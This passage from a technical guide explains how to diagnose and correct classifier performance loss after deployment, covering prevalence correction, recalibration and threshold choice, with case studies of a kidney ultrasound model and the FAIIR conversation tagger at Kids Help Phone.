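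- Agreement with a second model was 88% to 93%, the highest in its run. The second model had also come to label most traffic harmless, so the two agreed on the same mistakes.

Using these indicators to choose a model worked badly. In 12 trials, selecting by the confidence estimate never led to the best variant, and six times it led to one that missed every attack. Selecting by agreement led to the best variant twice, and three times to one that missed every attack.

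The guarantee from conformal prediction also failed. Sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time did so in as few as 1.6% of cases. The abstention rate was the only indicator that gave a correct warning in every trial, rising from roughly 10% to between 42% and 97%. However, every trial involved a severe shift, so the audit doesn't show how often a harmless change would trigger the same warning. Abstention also didn't make the remaining answers reliable. When the unadapted tree-based model did answer, it was correct 97.9% of the time in one direction but only 42.3% in the other.

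The audit covers one pair of datasets from artificial test networks, and the language used on a help line probably changes less abruptly than attack software does. The same failure could still occur there on a smaller scale if texters adopt a new expression for suicide and the classifier confidently gives low scores to messages that contain it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that information about such changes has to come from new labels.

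### Deciding what to label first

Label-free checks are most useful for deciding where to spend a limited labelling budget. When labels are slow or expensive, Kore and colleagues recommend using an alarm to trigger new labelling. An operator with several unlabelled batches could start with the one whose flag rate or score distribution has changed most since the same season a year earlier.

The operator should still label a random sample from every batch, because a change in the meaning of a tag may not trigger an alarm. The operator's records can also show reasons to label a batch whose scores look normal, such as a new tagging rule, a wave of new staff, or an update to a language model that supplies embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues recommend labelled checks at every such update.

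The classifier that separates old conversations from new ones can pick out the conversations in a batch that are most typical of the new period. A second model can be trained to predict the main model's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, and raise an alarm when the share of likely errors rises. Their error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but could still separate large errors from small ones. On shifted data, usually less than a quarter of the items they selected were false positives, and they found between 40% and 90% of the large errors.

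These results come from tables of data such as house prices, so an operator would have to test the method on conversations. The alarm also assumes that false leads don't become more common after the shift. This assumption matters less when people label the selected items, because each false lead then wastes only one label.

If the operator can label 300 conversations, they might choose 200 that are unfamiliar or that the classifier probably got wrong, and add a random sample of 100. They could then weight the results using each conversation's chance of selection, as described earlier.

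## Using the results to change thresholds, pipelines and models

A classifier can miss its pass mark in a silent run because of a fault in the data pipeline, a change in prevalence, scores that no longer match real frequencies, or a reduced ability to tell the classes apart. Each cause has its own remedy, and the labelled batch usually contains enough information to choose the right one.

### The order of diagnosis

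The operator can work down this list and stop when the classifier passes.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Results change abruptly on one date, live and replayed scores differ, fields are empty, or nearly all scores are the same | Pipeline fault | Repair the pipeline and score the batch again |
| AUC, recall and false positive rate hold steady, but precision and flag rate change | Changed prevalence | Rescale the scores, then review the threshold |
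| AUC holds steady, but recall and false positive rate both rise or both fall | Miscalibrated scores | Recalibrate on new labels or choose a new threshold |
| AUC falls, and no threshold meets the pass mark | Poor ranking | Retrain |

The operator should check the pipeline first because a fault there can produce any of the other patterns. If the operator retrains or recalibrates on faulty data, the classifier adapts to the fault and may fail again when someone repairs the pipeline. Retraining comes last because it costs the most and changes the classifier's behaviour everywhere. Several causes can occur together, so the operator should recalculate the results after each remedy.

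AUC can fall because the new batch contains more borderline conversations, even if the classifier has not got worse. If human reviewers also agree less often on the new batch than on old conversations, retraining may not help much.

A change in the inputs does not by itself show what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a failed join between two database tables replaces some users' activity counts with zeros, even though those users are no more likely to leave than before.

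The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the classifier's F1 without new labels, by reweighting old labelled users as described earlier. The average error was 0.01 when people really listened less, but 0.16 after the failed join, where assuming that F1 had not changed gave an error of 0.09. A second method, which assumed that only the recording had changed, had an error of 0.05 after the failed join and 0.41 when people listened less.

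The size of a fault is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A short delay in updating one important input may do much more harm than a failed join that empties a whole group of columns. The researchers therefore reproduce the fault on old labelled data and measure its effect. For example, if the log of a silent run shows that 30% of conversations arrived without their opening message, a help line can delete the opening message from a random 30% of its old labelled conversations and score them again. If recall drops by about as much as it did in the silent run, the missing messages probably explain the loss.

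Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a different order for medical systems already in use. They would first test whether the data have changed, then test whether performance has fallen by more than a set margin, then identify which groups of patients the change affects, and use the results to decide where to collect labels for recalibration. This order requires fewer labels, but a silent run has already produced some, so the operator can start from measured performance.

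Their scheme also has no separate step for pipeline faults, and they count changes in data collection as covariate shift. This can mislead in cases like the failed join. A recorded zero used to mean an inactive user but now often means an active one, so the relation between the recorded inputs and the label has changed. The fault therefore looks like concept shift, which would seem to call for retraining. Looking for affected groups still helps find the cause. If nearly all the new errors come from one version of an app, a software fault is more likely than a change in how young people write.

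### The kidney ultrasound trial

A pipeline fault can be hard to recognise, as it was with the kidney ultrasound model described earlier, whose AUC fell to 0.50 because of a change in file format. Infants with a swollen kidney often have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some also have painful tests, before doctors know whether they need surgery. Kwong and colleagues wanted to predict the need for surgery from two ultrasound images, and used the eventual decision to operate as the label.

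The original data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients, and 11% of the scans showed kidneys that later needed surgery. The researchers set the threshold on validation data to reach 90% recall, because they considered a missed case especially harmful. From August to December 2020, they ran the model silently on 523 new scans from 150 patients. A separate research team recorded its predictions.

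| Training data | Test data | Change to the model or data | AUC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random 20% of original | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | Silent trial 1 | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Original | Silent trial 1 | Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Original | Silent trial 1 | Age and side added, file format matched | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Original and silent trial 1 | Silent trial 2 | Age and side added, file format matched | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

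The model achieved a recall of 100% only by flagging every kidney, which left its specificity at 0%. No threshold could have separated the two groups. The 95% interval for the model's AUC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that it gave almost every scan the same score.

The researchers considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The new images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustment. Prevalence had also risen from 11% to 26%, but a change in prevalence alone can't lower AUC or specificity.

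The first attempted fix, giving the model the patient's age and the side of the body as extra inputs, raised AUC only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero produced 0.57, and setting every side to zero produced 0.54. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Putting the PNGs through the same preprocessing didn't help. Without any new training data, saving the processed images as JPEGs and loading them again raised AUC to 0.85, or to 0.84 for a model without age and side.

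If the researchers had retrained on the mixed files straight away, they might have hidden the fault. Kidneys in the PNG files needed surgery more than twice as often as those in the JPEG files, so a model could have learned to treat the file format as a sign of disease.

With the format matched, specificity was still only 32%, and recall was 98%, above the 90% target. Both figures suggest that the scores were now too high for the old threshold. A higher threshold would have lowered recall toward the target and reduced false alarms.

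Kwong and colleagues next retrained the model on the original data and the first silent trial, then tested it on 711 scans from 202 patients in a second silent trial. AUC was 0.91 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.94). This is better evidence than the 0.85, because the researchers had tried several fixes on the first trial's data before finding one that worked. The higher AUC doesn't show how much retraining helped, because the patients had also changed. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent.

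The second trial also shows why the operator should check prevalence before judging precision. The published figures imply that precision fell from about 34% in the first trial, after the format fix, to 20% in the second. It fell even though recall was almost the same and specificity was much better, because the share of kidneys that needed surgery had dropped from 26% back to 11%.

### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

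If only the prevalence has changed, the operator can correct the scores with a formula, without changing the classifier. The derivation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

Let s be a calibrated score for a conversation with text x, and let π be the prevalence in the data on which the score was calibrated. By Bayes' theorem,

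s / (1 − s) = [P(x | in class) / P(x | not in class)] × π / (1 − π).

The part in square brackets describes how much more typical the text is of the class than of other conversations. If the classes look the same as before, it doesn't change when the prevalence becomes π′. The corrected score s′ therefore satisfies the same equation with π′ in place of π. Dividing one equation by the other removes the part in brackets:

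s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose prevalence falls from 5% to 2% and a conversation scores 0.30. The conversation's old odds are 0.429. The ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old is (2/98) / (5/95), or 0.388. The conversation's new odds are 0.429 × 0.388 = 0.166, and its corrected score is 0.166/1.166, or about 0.14.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 old conversations that scored 0.30, about 30 belonged to the class and 70 did not. At the new prevalence, the 30 are multiplied by 2/5 to give 12, and the 70 grow to 72. The share in the class is now 12 out of 84, or 14%.

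The correction doesn't change the order of the conversations, so AUC stays the same. It changes which conversations the classifier flags only if the operator applies the threshold to the corrected scores. To flag conversations with at least a 30% chance of belonging to the class, the operator would now need a threshold of about 0.53 on the original scores, which raises precision but lowers recall.

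*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) both derive this correction by assuming that the items within each class look the same as before. This assumption also applies to conversations outside the class. If exams bring many more messages about school, the conversations that are not about suicide have changed, and the corrected scores for the Suicide tag may be wrong even if conversations about suicide read the same as before.

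The assumption is more plausible when the class causes the evidence, as when a disease causes the visible signs on a scan. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) asks developers to confirm this causal direction before using the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with cases where the inputs help cause a later outcome. A suicidal crisis shapes what someone writes, so the correction suits a tag for current suicidal thoughts. It is harder to justify for a classifier that predicts an attempt in the next 90 days.

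The operator can estimate the new prevalence from a random labelled sample. Saerens and colleagues also give a way to do it without labels:

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every new score to the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When the true prevalence in the test data was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved using the true prevalence. They also describe a statistical test of whether prevalence has changed. It was significant in all ten runs at each of the eight changed prevalences, and in none of the ten runs where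 prevalence was still 50%.

On real data whose classes had changed, the method's estimates moved in the wrong direction. In the network traffic studied by Ahmed and colleagues, attackers had switched tools. Harmless traffic fell from 44.9% of the training data to 28.5% of the next year's data, but the method estimated 75%. It also estimated that three kinds of attack each made up about 1% of the traffic or less, when each made up 14.2%. Correcting the scores with these estimates lowered average F1 by up to 0.15.

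If recall or the false positive rate, measured on labeled data, differs from the retrospective results by more than sampling error at any threshold, the operator should not rely on the prevalence correction alone.

### Recalibrating the scores

The prevalence correction also assumes that the scores were already accurate probabilities. If they were not, the operator needs labels to recalibrate them. Miscalibration shows up as a stable AUC while recall and the false positive rate rise or fall together. The probes for harmful prompts described earlier had this problem after some model updates.

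A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled data:

log odds of corrected score = a + b × log odds of original score.

The number a moves all the scores up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the ratio of prevalence odds. In the example above, a is the logarithm of 0.388, or −0.95. If a fit to the new labels gives b close to 1 and a close to −0.95, the change in prevalence explains the shift in the scores. If b is far from 1, something else has changed.

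A method that adjusts only the spread of a classifier's scores can't correct for a change in prevalence. Godau and colleagues showed this on 30 medical image tasks by resampling the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number, left calibration errors that grew with the shift. When they also added an offset for each class and weighted the old labelled images to match the new prevalences, the errors stayed close to zero. Basing decisions on the recalibrated scores reduced the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with no recalibration. Only one of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

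A model's original calibration may matter more than the shift. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sends customer messages to staff whenever its model is less than 90% confident. After a service failure, complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages. They simulated such changes on five text datasets and tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options without training on the task. A version of the label-free correction lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. But the error on hate speech was already about 28 points before the shift. Recalibrating on labelled data from before the shift lowered the errors far more than the label-free correction did.

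Flores and colleagues observe that a decision at a single threshold requires only that items scored above the threshold have a real probability above it, and that items scored below have one below it. An operator with few labels can therefore focus on calibration near the threshold. If prevalence is likely to vary, the scores have to be accurate over a wider range, because the equivalent threshold on the original scores will move. Good calibration is not enough by itself, since a classifier that gave every conversation a score equal to the prevalence would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

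### Choosing a threshold

With calibrated scores, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a conversation belongs to the class. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

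If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. FAIIR's main threshold of 0.25 would be right if a miss were three times as bad and the scores were calibrated. Its developers later adjusted the thresholds, as the next section describes.

This rule leaves out prevalence because the score already accounts for it. If prevalence falls from 5% to 2%, a threshold of 0.10 stays at 0.10 on the corrected scores but rises to about 0.22 on the original scores. An operator who corrects the scores therefore does not need a new threshold each time prevalence changes.

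The rule assumes that correct decisions carry no loss, but a correct flag on a help line still takes a reviewer's time. Elkan gives a more general version and warns against measuring losses from different baselines. Suppose checking any flag carries a loss of 1 and a miss carries a loss of 10. Flagging then carries a loss of 1 whether or not the conversation belongs to the class, and not flagging carries an average loss of 10p, so the threshold is 0.10. The simpler formula would give 1/11, or about 0.09. The difference is small here but grows when a miss is only slightly worse than a check.

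Some developers change the share of positive examples in the training data to shift a classifier's errors towards one kind. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on some standard methods. For classifiers that rank examples well but give unreliable probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

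Few services can agree on how harmful it is to miss a conversation about suicide. They can instead choose a target recall, as Kwong and colleagues did when they aimed for 90%, and set the threshold at the score that 90% of the labelled true cases reach. If the labels come from a weighted sample, the calculation has to use the weights. A fixed recall makes the likely number of misses clear but doesn't fix the workload, and when prevalence falls, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

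A service can also set the threshold according to how many conversations its reviewers can check. If they can check 40 of 300 a day, the threshold is the score that the top 13% of recent conversations reach. This method needs no labels, and it isn't affected if all the scores drift up or down together. But recall can fall without anyone noticing. If staff can check 590 of 10,000 conversations and prevalence rises to 10%, even a perfect classifier could bring them only 59% of the 1,000 true cases. The operator should therefore also set a minimum recall, and add staff if no threshold satisfies both requirements.

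### Tuning on one batch and testing on the next

An operator can't use the same batch to choose a threshold and to confirm that it works. Suppose the target is a recall of 80% and the batch contains 50 true cases. The operator picks the threshold that 40 of them reach, so recall on this batch is 80% whether the classifier is good or bad. Because the choice depends on only 50 cases, recall on new conversations of the same kind could easily be as low as 66% or as high as 88%.

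Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 has a similar problem. Among dozens of candidates, the best one scores highest partly because it happens to suit this batch, so its F1 will usually be lower on the next. The same applies when a team tries several repairs or retrained models and keeps the best.

Splitting the batch at random into two halves, one for tuning and one for testing, removes this kind of luck. It doesn't show whether the threshold lasts, because both halves come from the same weeks. A later batch tests both, and the operator can collect one regularly:

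1. The operator tests the frozen classifier on conversations from January to March. If it fails and the pipeline is sound, the operator uses the labels from these months to choose a new threshold.
2. The new threshold stays fixed while the operator tests it on conversations from April to June. This result decides whether the classifier passes.
3. After recording the result, the operator may use the labels from April to June to adjust the threshold again. Conversations from July to September then test the adjusted version.

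The operator tests the classifier on every batch before using that batch for tuning. The log stores scores as well as flags, so the operator can try a new threshold on later conversations without changing the running software. The labeled sample has to include conversations with scores around the new threshold. If it was concentrated near the old one, the estimate of how the new threshold performs may be very imprecise.

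If each batch contains few true cases, the operator can tune on several recent batches combined and keep the newest batch for testing. Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate threshold will pass by luck. If each such threshold has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of five passes is 23%. The operator should record every attempt and require a larger batch for the next test after a failure.

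A threshold can also fail the next test because the data have changed again. Godau and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to data with a different prevalence. If the best threshold changes a lot between batches, the operator may do better with the cost rule and regularly corrected scores than with a fixed threshold. Godau and colleagues call validation on data from the new setting indispensable, even with a full correction for prevalence.

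The kidney trial followed this scheme for its repairs and retraining. The threshold is less settled, because recall in the second trial was again well above the 90% target. Raising the threshold to bring recall down to the target on those data would have required a third batch to confirm the new value.

### A new threshold or a new model

A threshold change is quick and easy to reverse, and its effect is simple to predict from stored scores. However, it can only reduce false alarms at the expense of more misses, or the reverse. In the earlier example where precision fell from 68% to 45%, a higher threshold could restore precision only by lowering recall.

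Retraining is the remedy when AUC has fallen and the pipeline is sound. The operator needs to know whether the text is unfamiliar or the correct labels have changed, because the two call for different training data. *WATCH* (2025) describes a way to distinguish them with two monitors, one for the model's errors and one for the inputs alone. The method attributes the loss to unfamiliar inputs if both monitors raise an alarm, and to a changed relation between inputs and labels if only the error monitor does. However, both changes can happen at once, and the method would then miss the changed relation.

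When later conversations contain unfamiliar text, the operator can label some of them and add them to the old training data. When the tagging rules have changed, some old labels are wrong, and the operator has to relabel or remove them. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a survey of real examples in which changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the main cause of lost performance. It also presents a method for finding the few inputs responsible. In one medical dataset, respiratory failure became less closely associated with COVID-19 hospital admissions after the Omicron variant appeared. Help-line staff could use a similar analysis to find a phrase or tag whose meaning has changed, then relabel only the conversations it affects.

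The number of labels needed for training varies widely. In the study by Iqbal and colleagues, a fine-tuned classifier needed 100 to 250 labels to outperform Jev on hate speech. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests, and on another set it did not clearly outperform Jev even with the full training set. Moving a threshold changes only one number, so a few hundred true cases are often enough.

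A retrained model can also get worse at things the old one did well. *TRACE* (2026) notes that a retrained model's performance on the original population can change unpredictably even if the correct labels for the same inputs have not changed. The paper proposes a score for deciding whether to replace a model, based on how much the new model's outputs differ from the old one's and how much the data have shifted. An operator with labels can compare the two models directly on a later batch and on a sample of older conversations, and report results separately for each important class.

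A retrained model needs its own threshold, because the same score may now correspond to a different probability. The operator has to recalibrate the new model, choose its threshold on one batch and test the whole system silently on the next. If the service needs an improvement sooner, the operator can change the old model's threshold in the meantime, but only after confirming the new value on a later batch.

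## A crisis text line: the silent test of FAIIR at Kids Help Phone

FAIIR stands for Frontline Assistant: Issue Identification and Recommendation. Researchers at Kids Help Phone and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, built it to suggest tags for finished conversations, so that responders have less paperwork after exchanges that may have been distressing. The helpline uses the tags mainly in aggregate, to follow trends in young people's problems, support its staff and report to funders. Obadinma and colleagues published a preprint in 2024 and a journal version in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

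### How FAIIR assigns tags

FAIIR combines three versions of Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. The researchers first compared Longformer with three other models on 50,000 conversations. Longformer tied with a version of BERT trained on dialogue, at an F1 of 0.56. But BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the researchers could run Longformer on about 2,000, enough for roughly 95% of conversations.

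The researchers first hid 15% of the tokens in each conversation and trained the models to guess them, which taught the models how young people and responders write. They then trained the models to predict the responders' tags. They used 60% of the 703,975 conversations from January 2018 to February 2023 for training, 20% for validation and 20% as the retrospective test set. Some tags are far more common than others (Anxiety/Stress applies to more than 244,000 conversations and Prank to about 2,800), so the researchers trained two of the three models on conversations with rare tags more often than they occur in the data.

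The first stage used what the preprint calls the full training dataset. If that includes the conversations in the retrospective test set, the models had already trained on those texts, though not on their tags, and the retrospective results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

Each conversation is also given an extra opening sentence that states its priority before it goes into the models. A program owned by Crisis Text Line, another texting service, sets the priority from the young person's first message, using a list of 56 English and 73 French words. It rates about 87% of conversations as medium priority and 13% as high. FAIIR therefore depends on software its developers don't control. If Crisis Text Line revised the word list, FAIIR's inputs would change even if young people wrote as before.

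### A replay of eight months

The silent test used 84,832 conversations between 57,031 young people and 2,038 responders, from February to September 2023. The responders tagged the conversations as usual, without seeing FAIIR's output.

The preprint describes a replay, although it calls this prospective testing. It mentions no connection to the helpline's working system and reports no failed runs, late data or missing fields. The abstract says that the models were trained on 780,000 conversations, which is close to the old and new sets combined (788,807), but the methods section describes the later batch only as test data.

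A replay is closer to real use for FAIIR than for many classifiers, because FAIIR tags finished conversations and a working version would also have the complete transcript. However, an anonymisation program had replaced names and places in the text with a placeholder, and had sometimes removed whole sentences or harmless words such as "turkey". A working version would need to run the same program first, or it would receive text unlike its training data. The researchers named real-time tagging as their next step. If that means tagging while the young person is still writing, the silent test doesn't cover it, because FAIIR would have only part of the conversation.

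### The drop of "less than 2%"

At the main threshold of 0.25, the sample averages changed as follows.

| | Retrospective test set | Silent test | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.57 | −1 | −1.7% |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.79 | −2 | −2.5% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | −2 | −3.1% |

Obadinma and colleagues report that all three measures fell by less than 2%. They must mean percentage points, because recall and F1 fell by more than 2% of their earlier values. Even then, the claim holds only if the unrounded drops in recall and F1 were under two points. The scores are given to two decimal places, so each of these drops could be anywhere from one to three points.

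The drop is small but not due to chance. The preprint gives no confidence intervals, but the two test sets are large enough that the margin of error for the difference can't be much more than 0.4 points if conversations are independent. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the old and new data, such as natural disasters and political crises in 2023, but they didn't test that explanation. Other changes, such as a different mix of responders, could also have contributed.

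On average, FAIIR agreed with the responders almost as well in 2023 as it had on a random sample of the older data. That is a good result for a text classifier after eight months, and a smaller loss than several described earlier, but the average doesn't show whether agreement fell more for some conversations than others.

### Results for individual tags

The preprint's table of results by tag appears to contain a labelling error. For the silent test, recall is higher at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.25, which is impossible for a single set of scores because every conversation that reaches 0.5 also reaches 0.25. The retrospective results are in the expected order, so the researchers probably swapped the two silent rows.

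With the rows switched back, two tags did much worse than the average. F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for Testing, which responders use when someone is only trying out the service, and from 0.76 to 0.67 for 3rd Party, which marks a person seeking help for someone else. AUC barely changed for either tag, so FAIIR could still rank these conversations about as well as before. The likely causes of the drops in F1 are therefore a change in prevalence or a shift in the scores relative to the threshold.

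A change in prevalence could explain both drops. Among medium-priority conversations in the retrospective test set, precision for Testing was 0.42 and recall was 0.74. With recall and the false positive rate unchanged, F1 would drop to 0.38 if the tag became about half as common. For 3rd Party, a fall in prevalence of a third or slightly more would be enough to explain the drop. According to the preprint, the mix of tags was largely unchanged, apart from exceptions such as Did Not Engage, which became more common. But a change in one of the less common tags would be easy to miss. Responders may also have begun to use these two tags more sparingly, which would have the same effect on F1 even if the conversations were the same.

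At a threshold of 0.25, the retrospective results also vary by priority, which matters if a later batch contains more high-risk conversations.

| Tag | AUC, medium | AUC, high | Precision, medium | Precision, high | F1, medium | F1, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Anxiety/Stress | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Substance Abuse | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
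| Average | – | – | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The averages are similar at the two priority levels, and Obadinma and colleagues conclude that performance varies little between them. But F1 for Suicide is 19 points higher in high-priority conversations, and F1 for Substance Abuse is 14 points lower. F1 for Suicide is higher because suicide is much more common in the high-priority group, so a smaller share of the flags are wrong. FAIIR is no better at recognising suicide in that group, where its AUC is slightly lower.

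Some weak results are probably due more to the tags than to the classifier. Did Not Engage means that the person never replied to the greeting or first message, which anyone can see from the transcript. Yet AUC for this tag was only 0.86 in medium-priority conversations and 0.80 in high-priority ones. Responders probably use it more loosely than its definition allows, for example when someone stops replying halfway through. The lowest AUC, about 0.73, was for Other, which covers anything that doesn't fit the remaining tags.

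The helpline mostly counts tags, so the number FAIIR assigns also matters. The ratio of the classifier's tags to the responders' tags equals recall divided by precision. For Bully in medium-priority conversations, this ratio is 0.80/0.29, or about 2.8. For physical abuse it is 2.4, and for Anxiety/Stress 1.3. If the helpline replaced its responders' tags with FAIIR's, reported bullying would almost triple. Some of the extra tags may be right, since a busy responder can leave issues out, but the helpline could no longer compare new counts with old ones.

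### The review of 40 conversations

Twelve responders took part in the open and blind reviews. Three people read each conversation in each review. The researchers picked half of the conversations at random from those in the test set with four or more tags. They chose the rest to cover all 19 tags and to include unclear cases, such as long conversations with only one or two tags.

The blind reviewers marked some tags as primary and others as secondary. The researchers compared FAIIR with five versions of the right answer, ranging from only the primary tags the reviewers agreed on to every tag that at least one of them chose, and averaged the results. FAIIR's precision was 0.62 and its recall 0.82, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for the original tags. Its advantage therefore lay mostly in finding issues that the original responder hadn't recorded. The choice of long conversations with few tags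 favours FAIIR on this point, because those are where a responder is most likely to have left something out.

The preprint also reports that responders agreed with 90.9% of FAIIR's predictions. This figure very probably comes from the open review, where people accepted or rejected suggested tags. Vector Institute's *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025) places it in the silent test, but the preprint reports it with the expert review. The 90.9% agreement in the open review is much higher than the precision of 0.62 in the blind one. The two measures are defined differently, but part of the gap probably arises because accepting a plausible tag is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

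Some higher figures for FAIIR probably come from the same 40 conversations. Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, give its precision as 0.67, its recall as 0.82 and its F1 as 0.71. They compare it with a random baseline that assigns each tag with a probability of one half and has a recall of 0.55. The baseline's recall would be almost exactly 0.50 on the full retrospective test set of 140,795 conversations, so the comparison must use a small sample. These figures shouldn't be read as showing that FAIIR has improved since the silent test, where its F1 was 0.62.

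### The new thresholds

After the blind review, the researchers replaced the single threshold of 0.25 with three, according to how common each tag was. They wanted FAIIR to assign the most common tags less often and to catch more of the rare ones. The last column applies the cost rule from the previous section to each new threshold.

| Tags | New threshold | Cost of a miss that would justify it |
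|---|---|---|
| Anxiety/Stress, Depressed, Relationship | 0.4 | 1.5 false alarms |
| Suicide, Isolated | 0.3 | 2.3 false alarms |
| The other 14 tags | 0.2 | 4 false alarms |

If the scores were calibrated, using these thresholds would mean counting a missed prank as worse than a missed conversation about suicide. The scores for rare tags are probably too high, because those tags were unusually common in the training data for two of the models, and correcting for this would make the difference larger. The thresholds depend on how often responders use a tag, not on how much harm a miss does. This is tolerable while FAIIR only helps to record what a finished conversation was about, but it would not be if the helpline used the same thresholds to find people at risk, which the researchers mention as a possible later use. In medium-priority conversations, recall for Suicide was 0.84 at a threshold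 of 0.25 and 0.65 at 0.5, so raising the threshold to 0.3 loses some recall for the tag where it matters most.

Lowering the threshold for the rare tags also conflicts with the retrospective results. Of the 14 tags whose threshold fell to 0.2, 12 had a higher F1 at 0.5 than at 0.25 in medium-priority conversations. For physical abuse, F1 was 0.55 at the higher threshold and 0.45 at the lower one. A service that cares much more about missed tags than false alarms could still prefer the lower threshold, but the preprint doesn't give a tag-by-tag argument for it.

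The new thresholds raised average precision from 0.62 to 0.66 and lowered recall from 0.82 to 0.76, measured against the blind reviewers' tags. The researchers had used these reviews to choose the thresholds, so the silent batch was a better test of them.

The published results for that batch are hard to interpret, however. Recall for Depressed rises under the new thresholds, although according to the text its threshold went up from 0.25 to 0.4, which can't raise recall. The swapped rows may be the cause. In that case, the results labelled 0.25 would really be those for 0.5, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise recall. Otherwise, the researchers must have used thresholds other than those they list. Anyone who wants to adopt these values should first recalculate the results from the stored scores.

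### What the test could not cover

All the silent results measure agreement with the responders' unreviewed tags. Later work at the same helpline shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Badawi and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 tag 129 conversations from a longer list of 39 tags, and three experts tagged each conversation too. The same model output had a recall of 0.40 against all the tags that any expert chose, but 0.67 against only those that all three ranked in their top two. Accuracy against the stricter reference was 0.96, but since no conversation could have more than two such tags, a program that assigned no tags would have scored at least 0.95.

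Some young people and responders appear in both the training data and the silent batch. The researchers expected this overlap but couldn't measure it because the conversations weren't linked. The silent result therefore applies to the helpline's usual mix of new and returning users, and it is unknown whether FAIIR does worse with people writing for the first time. The optional demographic survey doesn't help much either, since only about 17% of users complete it.

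The batch runs from February to September, so it includes the end of one school year and the start of the next but not late autumn or the winter holidays. The preprint also reports the eight months together, although monthly results could have been calculated from the tags every conversation already had.

The fixed list of tags also limits the silent test. If young people begin to write about a problem that isn't on the list, the responder picks the nearest tag, and if FAIIR picks the same one, the test counts it as a success. The helpline's frontline experts noticed enough new themes to expand the list from 19 tags to 39. Badawi and colleagues then had Llama 3 write up to five short phrases about each conversation, and found subjects that the longer list lacked, such as forced marriage, immigration problems and the burden of caring for a relative. Experts judged 81% of the phrases accurate.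 Such phrases could supplement a silent test by showing which subjects the tags miss, though the researchers haven't yet tested the method on later conversations.

The helpline's traffic has also changed since 2023. Kids Help Phone's *Impact Report* (2025) describes an online messaging service, introduced in 2024, that accounted for 17% of texting volume that year. FAIIR was trained only on text messages sent by phone, and people may write differently in a browser. According to Kids Help Phone's *$3.2M Funding Secures AI-Powered Future for Youth Mental Health* (2026), texting conversations rose by 30% in 2025, to more than 273,000, and more users said ChatGPT had referred them. Conversations about suicide with children aged 12 and under rose by 43%. If all conversations with that age group grew by 30% too, the share about suicide rose by only about a tenth. Younger children may also describe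 suicidal thoughts in different words. An operator launching FAIIR now would need to repeat the silent test on recent conversations from both channels.

### Whether FAIIR is in use

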